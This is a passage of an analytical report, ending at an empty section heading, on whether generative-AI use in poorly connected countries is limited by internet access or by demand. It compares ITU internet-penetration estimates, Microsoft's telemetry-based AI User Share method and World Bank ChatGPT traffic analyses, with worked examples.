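# Internet access and AI use in low-connectivity economies: is uptake held back by access or by demand?

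## What national AI-use figures count, and who is offline

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Most people use it through a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. Rates of use vary widely. They are highest in rich countries and lowest in much of South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where a large part of the population does not use the internet. Researchers disagree about whether people in poor countries would use AI as readily as anyone else if they could get online, or whether many of them still would not, at least for now.

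National totals cannot settle whether access or demand holds back AI use, because they include people who are offline. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) started from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. They estimated that 12% of Zambians aged 15 to 64 used an AI tool, compared with 26% in the United States. When they divided the same users by the number of people online, the share was higher in Zambia (34%) than in the United States (28%).

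Microsoft's AI User Share is the percentage of the working-age population that uses AI, while the connected AI share is the percentage of internet users who do. Other researchers compute the connected AI share from other data and get very different results, so it always matters whose estimate is being cited.

### One total, two factors

The two Zambian figures fit together through a simple identity:

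AI users / population = (internet users / population) × (AI users / internet users)

The first fraction on the right is internet penetration, the share of a country's population that uses the internet. The second is the connected AI share, the share of internet users who use AI. Microsoft's two figures imply that about 34% of Zambians were online. Multiplying that by the connected AI share, also 34%, gives about 12%.

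The identity holds exactly if everyone who uses AI also uses the internet, which is close enough to true for chatbots, and if all three fractions describe the same people. Microsoft's fractions meet the second condition only roughly, because its AI-use figure is a share of people aged 15 to 64, while the penetration rate covers the whole population. Where there are many small children, penetration is higher among working-age adults than in the whole population, so dividing by the whole-population rate overstates the share of internet users who use AI.

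A national total of AI users doesn't distinguish between non-users who are offline and those who are online but don't use AI. Two hypothetical countries each have 100 people, 12 of whom use AI. In Country A, only 20 people are online, so the connected AI share is 12 out of 20, or 60%. In Country B, 80 people are online, so the share is 15%. The two countries would rank equally by national total, even though 80 of the 88 non-users in Country A are offline and 68 of the 88 in Country B are online.

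Indonesia and Zambia are a real but less extreme pair. Microsoft's AI User Share for Indonesia is just under 12%, almost the same as for Zambia, but roughly three-quarters of Indonesians are online and Microsoft's connected AI share there is only 16%.

If Country A caught up with Country B in internet use, the number of people online would rise from 20 to 80. The effect on AI use would depend on how many of the 60 newcomers took it up. If 60% did, the same share as among the 20 already online, the number of AI users would rise from 12 to 48. If only one in ten did, it would rise to 18.

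Selection is a problem here because people already online differ from those still offline in ways that also affect AI use. They are younger and more urban. In low-income countries, people aged 15 to 24 are 1.9 times as likely as everyone else to use the internet, according to *Measuring digital development* (2025) by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Only 14% of rural residents in these countries are online, little more than a third of the urban rate. Nearly everyone who writes about AI use among people online takes the number of internet users from ITU statistics.

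### How ITU counts people online

ITU's *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) defines an internet user broadly, as anyone who went online from any location in the last three months. They can use a computer, phone, tablet, games machine or television, on a fixed or mobile network. Someone who borrowed a phone ten weeks ago to send a message counts the same as someone who works online all day. The connected population, meaning everyone in a country who meets this definition, therefore includes many people who would find a long exchange with a chatbot difficult on their phone or hard to afford.

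The best figures on internet use come from household surveys. ITU sends national statistical offices a questionnaire every year to collect their survey results. Some countries ask about internet use annually, others every two or three years. More than 130 countries have supplied at least one survey, but ITU publishes figures for about 200 economies each year and estimates the rest. It describes the survey figures as "very reliable" and the estimates as less so.

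ITU prefers official data, then simple imputation, then models for any remaining gaps, according to a summary of its 2022 estimation round. One common form of imputation uses the value from a country with similar income and location. Where no country is similar enough, ITU fits a regression to a group of roughly comparable ones. It sends the results to governments and does not publish estimates they dispute. It also withholds some estimates in which its own statisticians have little confidence.

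Survey results can also take two years or more to appear, so ITU (2025) "nowcasts" the current year by projecting each country's internet use from its own past growth and that of countries with similar levels of use. It checks its estimates against other surveys, including the Gallup World Poll and UNICEF's household surveys. It also advises caution with the total number of users, since surveys rarely cover children under five.

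ITU's models estimate internet penetration using inputs that include national income per person, broadband subscriptions and prices. For a poor country without a recent survey, the estimate therefore depends partly on the country's low income. If an analyst divides the number of AI users by that estimate and then compares the result with income, any relationship they find will partly reflect how the estimate was made. This matters most for the countries at the centre of the dispute over access and demand.

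ITU's *The next frontier* describes an attempt to improve on existing figures, using a model trained on census data from Kenya, Uganda and Ghana, with trial maps of internet use in Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. Early results are encouragingly close to the official figures, but where an official figure is itself an estimate, matching it is a weaker test than matching a new survey would be.

### The latest totals, and why they move

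On 3 November 2026, ITU (2026) estimated that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, leaving about 2 billion offline. By the World Bank's income classification, 93% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. According to the 2025 edition, 57% of women and 69% of men were online in lower-middle-income countries, compared with about nine in ten of both sexes in upper-middle-income countries.

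These rates limit how much internet penetration alone can explain. If the connected AI share were the same everywhere, high-income countries would have 2.9 times as many AI users per head as low-income countries, because 93 is 2.9 times 32. If 30% of people used AI in a rich country and 5% in a poor one, the gap would be sixfold. Penetration at the average rates would account for a factor of about three, leaving a factor of about two unexplained.

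The same calculation a year earlier would have given a different result, because ITU revises its figures with every edition. The table shows each set of estimates as ITU first published it.

| Edition | People online | People offline | High-income penetration | Low-income penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 billion | 2.6 billion | 93% | 27% |
| 2025 | 6.0 billion | 2.2 billion | 94% | 23% |
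| 2026 | 6.3 billion | 2.0 billion | 93% | 32% |

Internet use in the poorest countries almost certainly did not fall and then jump, as the low-income column suggests. ITU (2024), which published the 27% figure, also reported that internet use in these countries was growing by 8.5% a year, faster than in any other group. At that pace, it should have reached about 29% in 2025. The 23% published instead came from new data and new estimates. Growth near 8.5% a year also could not have raised the figure from 23% to 32% in twelve months. Some of the movement may also come from countries changing income groups, since the World Bank reclassifies economies every year.

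ITU says that it revises its estimates. Its 2026 release raised the 2025 total of people online from 6.0 to 6.1 billion, and its 2025 edition had raised the 2024 total from 5.5 to 5.8 billion. The safe practice is to take a whole series from one edition and never compare figures across editions.

These revisions affect studies of AI use. Suppose 6% of the population uses AI in a low-income country with average internet penetration. Its connected AI share is 22% with the 2024 edition's rate, 26% with the 2025 edition's and 19% with the 2026 edition's, even though AI use is the same in each case. Microsoft's average for better-connected countries is 20%, so the country appears to be ahead of them or behind them depending on the edition used.

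### Access and demand

The dispute is usually described as a choice between access and demand. A person has access to an AI tool if they have the network, device and electricity to use it and can afford the price. Demand means that a person who could use the tool wants to, at the price and quality on offer. Latent demand is the use that would appear if a barrier to access were removed. Current use alone cannot reveal it, so the best evidence comes from observing what people do after a barrier is removed.

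Internet penetration and the connected AI share do not cleanly separate access from demand. Some people are offline because they see no use for the internet, and ITU treats 95% penetration as universal because some people may never want to connect. Many people who are online have poor access to AI. In 2026 the average mobile broadband subscription carried 3.4 gigabytes of data a month in low-income countries, against 20 in high-income countries. A low connected AI share could therefore mean that people do not care for chatbots, cannot afford the data, or find that chatbots handle their language badly. The identity shows which group to look at, but finding out why they do not use AI takes other evidence.

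The offline population can be divided in a similar way. The coverage gap is the number of people who live without a mobile broadband signal, and the usage gap is the number who live within coverage but do not use mobile internet. About 97% of the world's population now lives within reach of at least a 3G network, which leaves roughly 250 million people without coverage. Since 2 billion people are offline, most of them must live where there is already a signal.

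Economists call the number of people who use a tool the extensive margin, and the amount each person uses it the intensive margin. The identity covers only the extensive margin, so a student who asks a chatbot one question a month and a programmer who uses one all day each add one to the count. Statistics based on website visits mix the two margins, because a hundred visits may come from a hundred people or from one person.

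### What the answer is worth

Governments, development banks and donors have to decide what to pay for. If access is the obstacle, the money should go to networks, cheaper data and devices. If people online have little use for AI as it stands, the case is stronger for funding skills training, tools that work in local languages, and products that meet local needs.

If ten more people came online in the invented Country A and behaved like those already online, six of them would use AI. In Country B, only one or two would. If connectivity stayed the same but the share of internet users who use AI rose by ten percentage points, Country A would gain two AI users and Country B would gain eight. The gain from raising either factor depends on the size of the other, so a programme that works well in one country may achieve little in another with the same national total. Costs also differ, and an internet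 connection is worth having for many reasons besides AI.

Misra and colleagues recommend investment in infrastructure, affordable internet and digital literacy, though they acknowledge that newly connected people may have weaker skills or poorer connections than earlier users. The World Bank, writing about internet use in general, puts less weight on networks alone. It argues that many households already have a network available but struggle to pay for using it, and that many people also lack the skills to use it. People who agree that access is the problem can therefore still disagree about whether to spend money on masts or handsets.

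There are three competing explanations for why total AI use is low in poorer countries. The first is that access is the main barrier, because people there who get online use AI about as much as people elsewhere, but few are online. The second is that use is low even among people online, so connecting everyone would still leave a wide gap with richer countries. The third is that poorer countries are following the same path as richer ones, only later, so comparing them at a single date makes a delay look like a barrier.

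## The view that access is the main barrier

In some of the least connected countries, the minority who are online appear to use AI about as much as people online elsewhere. The case for access as the main barrier rests on that pattern, and Misra and colleagues make that case most fully. Unlike a survey, their evidence doesn't depend on people remembering or admitting that they used a chatbot, because Windows computers record the visits. But many people in poor countries go online only by phone, and the Windows data do not cover them. Most of the method consists of estimating everyone else's AI use from the Windows data.

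### From Windows computers to a national figure

Misra and colleagues summarise AI User Share as a product of three terms:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first term comes from telemetry. The researchers look at people who use Windows on a PC or tablet, for any purpose, for at least 90 minutes a month. This threshold keeps barely used computers from lowering the AI rate. They then count how many of these users visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's own Copilot, and regional products such as ERNIE Bot and GigaChat.

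Windows users can refuse to share this data, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers mix its own figure with the global one:

adjusted share = (a / A) × country's share + (1 − a / A) × global share

Here *a* is the country's opt-in rate and *A* is the global average. A country with half the average opt-in rate gets an equal mix of the two figures, and a country above the average keeps its own figure.

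For the second term, the researchers count the active Windows devices in a country and divide by Windows's share of the PC and tablet market, which they take from the web analytics company StatCounter. That gives an estimate of all such devices, whoever made the software. Dividing again by the number of people aged 15 to 64 gives devices per person, *d*. In well-equipped countries *d* can exceed one, so they rescale it:

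device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (d − lowest d) / (90th-percentile d − lowest d)

The country with the fewest computers per person scores 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. Misra and colleagues add the 0.1 because countries with very few computers would otherwise get unrealistically low estimates of AI use. They label this term the share of people with a desktop device, but it is a score relative to other countries.

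Multiplying the adjusted share by the device factor gives desktop AI users as a share of working-age people, *D*. To add phones, the researchers multiply *D* by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in the country, again from StatCounter, which gives a mobile share, *M*. If the ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead. This step assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as the rest of their browsing. Some people use AI on both, so the last step removes the double count:

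AI User Share = D + M − (D × M)

The product D × M is the expected overlap if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. They probably are more likely, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may therefore be slightly too high.

A hypothetical country has 10 million people of working age. Among its active Windows users, 32% visit AI sites, compared with a global average of 24%. Its opt-in rate is 45%, which is three-quarters of the global average of 60%. The adjusted share is therefore three-quarters of 32% plus a quarter of 24%, or 30%.

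The country has 1.2 million active Windows devices. Windows has 80% of the market, so there are 1.5 million devices in all, or 0.15 per person. If the lowest ratio anywhere is 0.05 and the 90th percentile is 0.95, the device factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.10 / 0.90), or 0.2. Desktop AI users are then 30% × 0.2, or 6% of working-age people. If phones generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, mobile AI users are 9%. The overlap is 6% of 9%, or 0.54%, so the AI User Share is 6 + 9 − 0.54, or about 14.5%. With half the population online, the connected AI share is 29%.

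More than half of that estimate comes from phones, where the researchers observe nothing directly, and the device factor of 0.2 is higher than the country's actual 0.15 devices per person. Dividing by a low rate of internet use magnifies any such error, which is one reason estimates for people online differ.

The published figures cover 147 economies and draw on data from late 2024 onwards, but only 111 have their own estimates. The others have too little traffic or fewer than 2 million people, so Misra and colleagues pool them with their neighbours. Uganda, Tanzania, Ethiopia and five other East African countries share one figure, 6.4%. Dividing that by Uganda's own rate of internet use gives a connected AI share of 66%, which is not believable because it exceeds Singapore's 61%. Misra and colleagues sensibly leave pooled countries out of their main comparison, but this excludes many of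 the poorest countries the test is meant to be about, including Burundi, Chad, Malawi and Niger.

Microsoft's later reports also list internet penetration among the adjustments behind AI User Share. The formulas in the technical paper contain no such term.

### The 15 least connected economies

Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 economies with the lowest internet penetration among the 111, where between 27% and 61% of people were online. On average, 9% of working-age people in these 15 economies used AI, compared with 17% across all 111. Among people online, however, average use was higher in the 15 economies, at 23%, than in the other countries, at 20%.

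Pakistan's AI use rises as steeply as Zambia's when only people online are counted, from 10% of working-age people to 33% of those online. Misra and colleagues also say that more than one in four people online use AI in Côte d'Ivoire and Guatemala, though their country table puts Guatemala just under 24%. The table below compares these four countries with three other poorly connected ones and three rich ones. Its figure for the share of people online is inferred from the two AI figures.

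| Economy | People online | AI User Share | Connected AI share (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 34% | 12% | 34% |
| Pakistan | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 42% | 11% | 26% |
| Guatemala | 57% | 14% | 24% |
| Kenya | 36% | 8% | 22% |
| Bangladesh | 45% | 6% | 14% |
| Sri Lanka | 52% | 6% | 12% |
| United States | 94% | 26% | 28% |
| Germany | 94% | 27% | 28% |
| Japan | 88% | 17% | 19% |

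If these figures are right, internet users in Pakistan, where GDP per person is about $1,400, use AI at a higher rate than internet users in the United States, where GDP per person is about $83,000. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots are a product for rich countries.

The averages for the two groups imply that about 39% of people were online in the 15 economies, against roughly 85% elsewhere. If people online used AI equally everywhere, total AI use in the 15 would be a little under half the level of the other countries. It was a little over half. The difference in internet penetration therefore accounts for slightly more than the whole gap in AI use.

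The three-point lead is less certain than the disappearance of the gap. A simple average of the figures in the country table reverses the order, giving about 21% for the 15 least connected economies and 23% for the rest. Misra and colleagues do not state how they averaged, but weighting by population would explain the difference. Pakistan would then strongly influence the result, because it is the most populous of the 15 and has one of the two highest connected AI shares. Both methods put the two groups close together among people online, and the access argument depends only on that.

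A bigger limitation is that the comparison group includes every other country with its own estimate, not just rich ones, and AI use is low in many of them. Microsoft's connected AI share is 10% in Thailand and 6% in Uzbekistan, where about nine in ten people are online, compared with 38% in the United Kingdom and 45% in France. Well-connected countries with little AI use therefore lower the average that people online in the 15 economies keep up with. Thailand and Uzbekistan are also hard for the access view to explain, because AI use is low there even though nearly everyone is online.

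The 15 economies also differ from one another. Sri Lanka and Bangladesh have connected AI shares less than half of Zambia's, although a larger proportion of their people are online. In the country table, the three economies with the lowest internet penetration (Papua New Guinea, Pakistan and Zambia) have the highest connected AI shares in the group. Selection would produce this pattern, because a smaller online minority tends to have a higher proportion of students and office workers in cities. Overestimating the number of AI users in countries with few computers would also produce it.

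### From current users to latent demand

Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier in these countries is "access, not a lack of demand among those already online". Here they are careful to limit their claim about demand to the people their data cover. Elsewhere they go further, describing "substantial latent demand" and inferring that limited internet access, not user demand, is the major obstacle in many lower-income countries. That inference holds only if people who are now offline would use AI at roughly the same rate as those already online.

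Wider internet access could close most of the gap even if new internet users were less likely to use AI than current ones. Suppose internet penetration in the 15 economies rose from 39% to 85%. If the newcomers used AI at the current users' rate of 23%, total use would rise from 9% to about 20%, above the 17% average for all 111 countries. At half that rate, total use would still reach 14%. Reaching 17% would require about 17% of newcomers to use AI, which is three-quarters of the current rate. If only a few per cent of them did, most of the gap would remain and the access view would fail.

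The comparison may also understate demand in poor countries. Internet users there typically have smaller data allowances than those in rich countries, and chatbots often handle their languages less well. If they use AI just as much despite these handicaps, they may want it more. In that case, removing the handicaps as well as the connection barrier would raise use by more than the simple calculation implies.

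Misra and colleagues note near the end of their paper that newcomers to the internet may have weaker skills or poorer connections. This caveat deserves more prominence, because in Zambia it applies to the two-thirds of the population who were offline. It would be fairer to compare Zambia's online third with the most urban and educated third of Americans, who probably use AI at well above the average US rate of 28%. However, the telemetry does not include the data on age, schooling or income needed to do this.

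The researchers checked their findings against Google Trends, which measures a search term's popularity relative to other searches in the same place. They report exceptionally high relative interest in "ChatGPT" in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, and take this as evidence of latent demand in less connected countries.

The check is useful because it does not depend on Windows, but it is weaker than claimed. Around four in five people in Peru and Panama are online, so neither country is especially poorly connected. Sri Lanka is poorly connected, but Microsoft's connected AI share there is 12%, among the lowest of the 15. Either many Sri Lankans search for ChatGPT without becoming regular users, or the telemetry misses many who do use it. In both cases, Sri Lanka does not confirm the estimates. Pakistan and Nepal fit better, with connected AI shares of 33% and 22%. In all five countries,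 search data come only from people who are already online, so they cannot show what the rest would do if they had access.

The advice to invest in connectivity and digital literacy follows from the argument about latent demand. Because of the caveat about newcomers, Misra and colleagues add that literacy programmes should suit future users and accompany spending on networks.

### How Microsoft and others have restated the claim

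In November 2025, Microsoft brought the argument to a wider public and broadened what counts as a barrier. Its *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) said that adoption was fastest where connectivity and digital infrastructure were strongest, and that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal* restated the figure as nearly half the world lacking what they need to access AI tools.

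Four billion is far more than the 2.2 billion people whom ITU counted as offline that month. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft also included people who are online but lack basic digital skills. A summary of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes a chart that narrows the world's population in steps, first to people with electricity, then to internet users, and then to internet users with basic information and data literacy. Regional figures that Microsoft later published imply that a little under half the world's people, or nearly four billion, lack such skills. If Microsoft did count this way, well over a billion of the four billion already have a connection. A new mast or a cheaper data plan would not be enough for them, though teaching them to use their connection may be worthwhile.

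The same report includes a qualification that the technical paper does not. Even after adjusting for GDP and internet access, AI use is lower in countries where the dominant languages are low-resource, meaning that little text in them is available for training AI models.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) shifted the emphasis from internet connections to AI tools. The company argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had lowered the barriers to AI by offering a capable chatbot for free, without the credit card or paid upgrade that Western services can require. It estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, helped by promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. This supports the access view if price had been keeping people from using AI. But high use could also come from people switching from another chatbot, and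 the estimate does not separate them from first-time users.

China is a better test of what a new chatbot can do, because Misra and colleagues tracked total AI use there. The share of working-age people using AI rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. Internet penetration cannot have changed nearly as much in a few months. Chinese internet users already had domestic chatbots, so many of the new users probably could have used AI earlier but had not. Microsoft's data on China are patchy, but a jump this large suggests that product quality and publicity can matter a great deal among people who already have a connection.

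Evidence from South Korea supports a similar conclusion. Almost everyone there was already online when AI use rose from 26% to 31% during 2025. Microsoft attributed the rise to government policy, better AI performance in Korean and a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

By May 2026 the company was again placing the gap between rich and poor regions at the door of missing foundations. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), it attributed the divide to limited access to reliable electricity, internet connectivity and digital skills. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) repeated the explanation. The report's own figures allow a rough check:

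| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet use | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI User Share | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing AI use by internet use puts the share of internet users who use AI at about 31% in the Global North, Microsoft's term for the developed economies, and 23% in the Global South. The gap is smaller among people online but does not close. If internet use in the South rose to the Northern level and that share stayed at 23%, total AI use there would rise from 15.4% to about 21%, closing just under half of the 12-point gap. The calculation is crude because the internet figures are from 2024 and cover all ages, but the result is very different from that for the 15 economies, where internet penetration accounted for the whole gap.

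The two results differ mainly because they compare different groups. In the 15 economies, so few people are online that internet penetration largely determines the total. Microsoft's Global South also includes large countries where most people are online, such as China, India and Indonesia, and penetration explains less there. Access can therefore be the main barrier in Pakistan or Zambia but not in the developing world as a whole.

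Other institutions have tended to list access as a barrier without ranking it first. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity and connectivity as constraints alongside data, skills, management and institutions. It recommends adapting affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs. This advice makes most sense if general-purpose chatbots serve many people poorly even after they get online.

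## The view that use stays low even among people online

Internet users in rich countries appear far more likely to use ChatGPT than those in poor ones. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, estimated that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used it in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. If that is right, wider internet access alone would do little to raise AI use in the poorest countries. Even if everyone there came online and adopted ChatGPT at the same rate as current internet users, less than 1% of the population would use it.

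Like Misra and colleagues, these World Bank researchers divide the number of AI users by the number of internet users. The two teams' estimates are close for the United States, at 29% and 28%, but differ widely for poor countries.

### From website visits to a share of internet users

Liu and Wang had introduced the method a year earlier in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024). They used website traffic estimates sold by the company Semrush instead of surveys, which are slow, expensive and rare in developing countries.

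Semrush cannot see every visit to a website, so it estimates each site's monthly visits, unique visitors and average visit length. It bases these estimates on click records from large panels of internet users, signals from tracking codes in web pages, and server logs. Together, these sources cover about 25 billion web addresses a day. Semrush assigns visits to countries by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

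In the simplest version of this approach, if a panel contains one in every 1,000 of a country's internet users, 40 panel members who visit ChatGPT represent 40,000 visitors. Semrush's models are more elaborate, and they are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how well they work in countries with few panel members.

Liu and colleagues expanded the original list of 40 generative AI websites to 60, excluding general services with AI features, such as Bing. Their main results cover only ChatGPT because it was the only site for which they had consistent counts of both users and visits. ChatGPT received 77% of the traffic to the 60 sites in April 2025. The researchers compared that month with April 2024 because ChatGPT changed its web address in May 2024, which caused some temporary double counting.

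The last step is to divide the number of ChatGPT users by the number of internet users, which comes from ITU. In the United States, for example, 92.9 million ChatGPT users make up 28.9% of people online. The World Bank's *README for Reproducibility Packages*, which accompanies the paper, lists the internet series and the code, but Semrush's licence keeps the traffic data private.

Liu and Wang checked the traffic estimates against Google searches for "ChatGPT". Both rose steeply after the chatbot's launch and levelled off after mid-2023. This match supports the estimated worldwide trend, but it is only weak evidence that Semrush's traffic levels for Chad or Uganda are accurate.

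### The gap between income groups

Liu and colleagues split ChatGPT visits per internet user into the extensive and intensive margins:

ChatGPT visits / internet users = (ChatGPT users / internet users) × (ChatGPT visits / ChatGPT users)

The first fraction on the right is a connected AI share that counts only ChatGPT. The second is the number of monthly visits per user.

| Income group | Share of internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2024 | April 2025 | Visits per user, April 2024 | April 2025 | Visits per internet user, April 2024 | April 2025 |
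|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.3% | 24.3% | 5.2 | 8.0 | 0.89 | 1.95 |
| Upper-middle | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.5 | 7.8 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle | 3.9% | 4.7% | 5.8 | 8.2 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Low | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.7 | 12.4 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| World | 7.2% | 9.5% | 5.4 | 8.0 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

In April 2025, an internet user in a high-income country was about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country. According to ITU's 2024 edition, the latest when Liu and colleagues collected their data, 93% of people in high-income countries were online, compared with 27% in low-income countries, a ratio of 3.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap of roughly 120 to one in ChatGPT users per head, and most of that gap comes from differences in use among people who are already online.

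Low use in upper-middle-income countries is harder to explain by a lack of access. About nine in ten people there are online, nearly as many as in rich countries, yet the share of internet users who used ChatGPT was less than a quarter as high. China accounts for part of this gap, because it has a large share of the group's internet users and ChatGPT received only 28% of the generative AI traffic that Semrush recorded there in May 2025. But China is not a lower-middle-income country, so it cannot explain the 4.7% share in that group.

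Liu and colleagues report similar gaps for all 60 tools together, with 1.9 visits per internet user in high-income countries, 0.5 and 0.4 in the two middle-income groups, and 0.08 in low-income countries. These figures look like an error, because they are almost identical to those for ChatGPT alone, and the high-income figure is slightly lower, which is impossible if the other 59 sites had any visitors. They add little to the evidence on ChatGPT use.

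Individual countries follow the same pattern. The 15 countries where the largest share of internet users use ChatGPT are all high-income, led by Singapore at 75% and Luxembourg at 53%. Eritrea and Chad are among the lowest.

### Did the gap widen?

Liu and colleagues conclude that high-income countries are pulling ahead. In those countries, the share of internet users on ChatGPT grew by 41% in a year and visits per ChatGPT user grew by 56%, so visits per internet user more than doubled (1.41 × 1.56 ≈ 2.2). In lower-middle-income countries, the share grew by 19% and visits per ChatGPT user by 41%, so visits per internet user rose by 68%. On a log scale, about two-thirds of that 68% increase came from existing users visiting more often.

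In lower-middle-income countries, the number of ChatGPT users grew by 37%, not far behind the 43% in high-income countries, but the share of internet users who use it rose by only 19%. The number of internet users in the calculation must therefore have grown by about 15%. Some of that growth may come from ITU revising its figures. If much of it was real, the connected population was growing quickly and the newcomers were slower to take up ChatGPT than the people already online, as one would expect from selection.

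Whether the gap between low-income and high-income countries widened depends on the measure. The difference grew from 17 to 24 percentage points, but the ratio of the high-income share to the low-income share fell from about 66 to 36, because the low-income share more than doubled from almost nothing. Lower-middle-income countries fell further behind on both measures, which makes them the clearest case of a widening gap.

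Liu and Wang's earlier paper was more hopeful. It found that middle-income countries produced more than half of ChatGPT's traffic in March 2024, and that India, with 14% of US GDP, had more than half as much generative AI traffic as the United States. In the data that Liu and colleagues extracted a year later, the middle-income share for April 2024 is about 44%. Semrush revises its past estimates and countries change income groups, so the share can fall below half even if nobody's behaviour changes. Total traffic is also a poor guide to use among people online in countries as populous as India.

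### Why the few users in low-income countries visit so often

ChatGPT users in low-income countries visited it 12.4 times a month in April 2025, compared with 8.0 times in high-income countries. They also stayed longer, for more than 20 minutes a visit compared with about 15. In total, they spent around four hours a month on it, twice as long as users in high-income countries. This would be surprising if people in low-income countries had little use for chatbots.

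Liu and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is selection. Someone who overcomes high costs, a poor connection and a lack of information about AI is likely to be a keen user, such as a student or freelancer, while the average in rich countries includes many occasional users. The second is substitution, since ChatGPT may stand in for a tutor, textbook or professional adviser that people in richer countries can find. The third is that people with poor access may save up their questions, or ask on behalf of others who cannot get online.

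ChatGPT users in low-income countries probably visit more often mainly because they are a more select group. They make up 0.7% of internet users there and should be compared with the keenest 0.7% of internet users in high-income countries, who are only about 3% of ChatGPT users in those countries and almost certainly visit more than 12 times a month. The lead of low-income countries in visits per user also shrank from 70% to 54% between 2024 and 2025, as their user numbers grew. But selection fits the early data less well. In April 2023, users in low-income countries should have been an even more select group, yet users in every income group visited about five times a month.

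Substitution is plausible, but the traffic data don't test it. People who save up questions would make longer and, if anything, fewer visits, so this can help explain the 20 minutes but not the 12.4 visits. Asking questions on other people's behalf could explain both.

Some of the pattern may also come from counting devices rather than people. Liu and Wang warn that Semrush can count one person with several devices as several users. This would inflate the user count in rich countries and lower their measured visits per user. Where several people share a phone or computer, Semrush would count too few users and overstate visits per user.

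This problem affects the estimates of what share of internet users use ChatGPT and how often they visit, but not total visits per internet user, which were still about 23 times as high in high-income countries. If users in low-income countries visited only eight times a month, like those in rich countries, the same traffic would imply that about 1% of internet users there used ChatGPT instead of 0.7%. ChatGPT had only about 0.7 million users across all low-income countries, so their frequent visits are better evidence about its value to them than about latent demand among everyone else.

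### What predicts growth

Liu and colleagues also asked which countries added the most ChatGPT use between April 2024 and April 2025. They used a regression to estimate how the increase varied with internet penetration, GDP per person and fixed broadband speed, each with the other two held constant. They ran the same regression for Google as an example of a mature service.

| | ChatGPT visits | ChatGPT users | Google visits | Google users |
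|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet penetration, per percentage point | 0.031 | 0.028 | −0.012 | −0.010 |
| Logarithm of GDP per person | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.157 | 0.171 |
| Share of variation explained | 67% | 67% | 12% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that a country with twice the GDP per person of another, but the same internet penetration and broadband speed, would add about 54% more ChatGPT visits per head. Internet penetration that is ten percentage points higher is associated with adding about 36% more visits. Broadband speed made no clear difference. Results for the chatbots Gemini and Claude were broadly similar, but for Google the link with income was weak and the link with internet penetration slightly negative. Liu and colleagues infer that new AI tools depend more on a country's basic conditions than mature websites do.

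GDP per person still matters for ChatGPT use when internet penetration is held constant, which supports the view that penetration cannot account for the whole gap between countries. If people online used ChatGPT equally everywhere, GDP per person should make little difference after that adjustment.

The penetration result is less informative than it looks because it measures added visits per head of population, which rise as more people come online even if each internet user behaves the same. In a country where 30% of people are online, ten more percentage points mean a third more internet users, which is close to the 36% in the regression. The association is clearly stronger than the number of people online would suggest only in better-connected countries, where ten points are a smaller proportional increase.

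The contrast with Google is weaker still, because Liu and colleagues measured growth differently for the two services. For ChatGPT, they took the logarithm of the visits added per head. For Google, they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two years' figures, because traffic fell in some countries and the logarithm of a negative change is undefined. If monthly visits per head doubled from 1 to 2 in a rich country and from 0.01 to 0.02 in a poor one, the Google measure would show equal growth, but the ChatGPT measure would put the rich country far ahead because it added 100 times as many visits. Liu and colleagues say that their results are qualitatively robust, but when rich countries start from a much higher level, the ChatGPT measure almost guarantees a strong link between income and "growth".

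Liu and Wang's 2024 paper has a fairer comparison because they measured both ChatGPT and Google use by total monthly visits. A country with twice the GDP per person had about 45% more ChatGPT visits and 48% more Google visits, with population, age structure and internet penetration held constant. This suggests that income matters about as much for search engine use as for chatbot use.

A correlation across countries also can't show why income matters. Richer countries have more office jobs, more schooling, better devices and more affordable data plans. Some of these affect access and others affect demand, and GDP per person reflects all of them. When Liu and Wang added measures of infrastructure, industry and education, the coefficient on income fell from 0.54 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that income itself is not the obstacle, but it doesn't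 establish what is, partly because Liu and Wang filled gaps in the added measures with predictions from each country's income and population. Where data on digital skills are missing, for instance, the "skills" variable is partly a measure of income. They say they were looking for correlations, not causes.

### Newer publications, the same data

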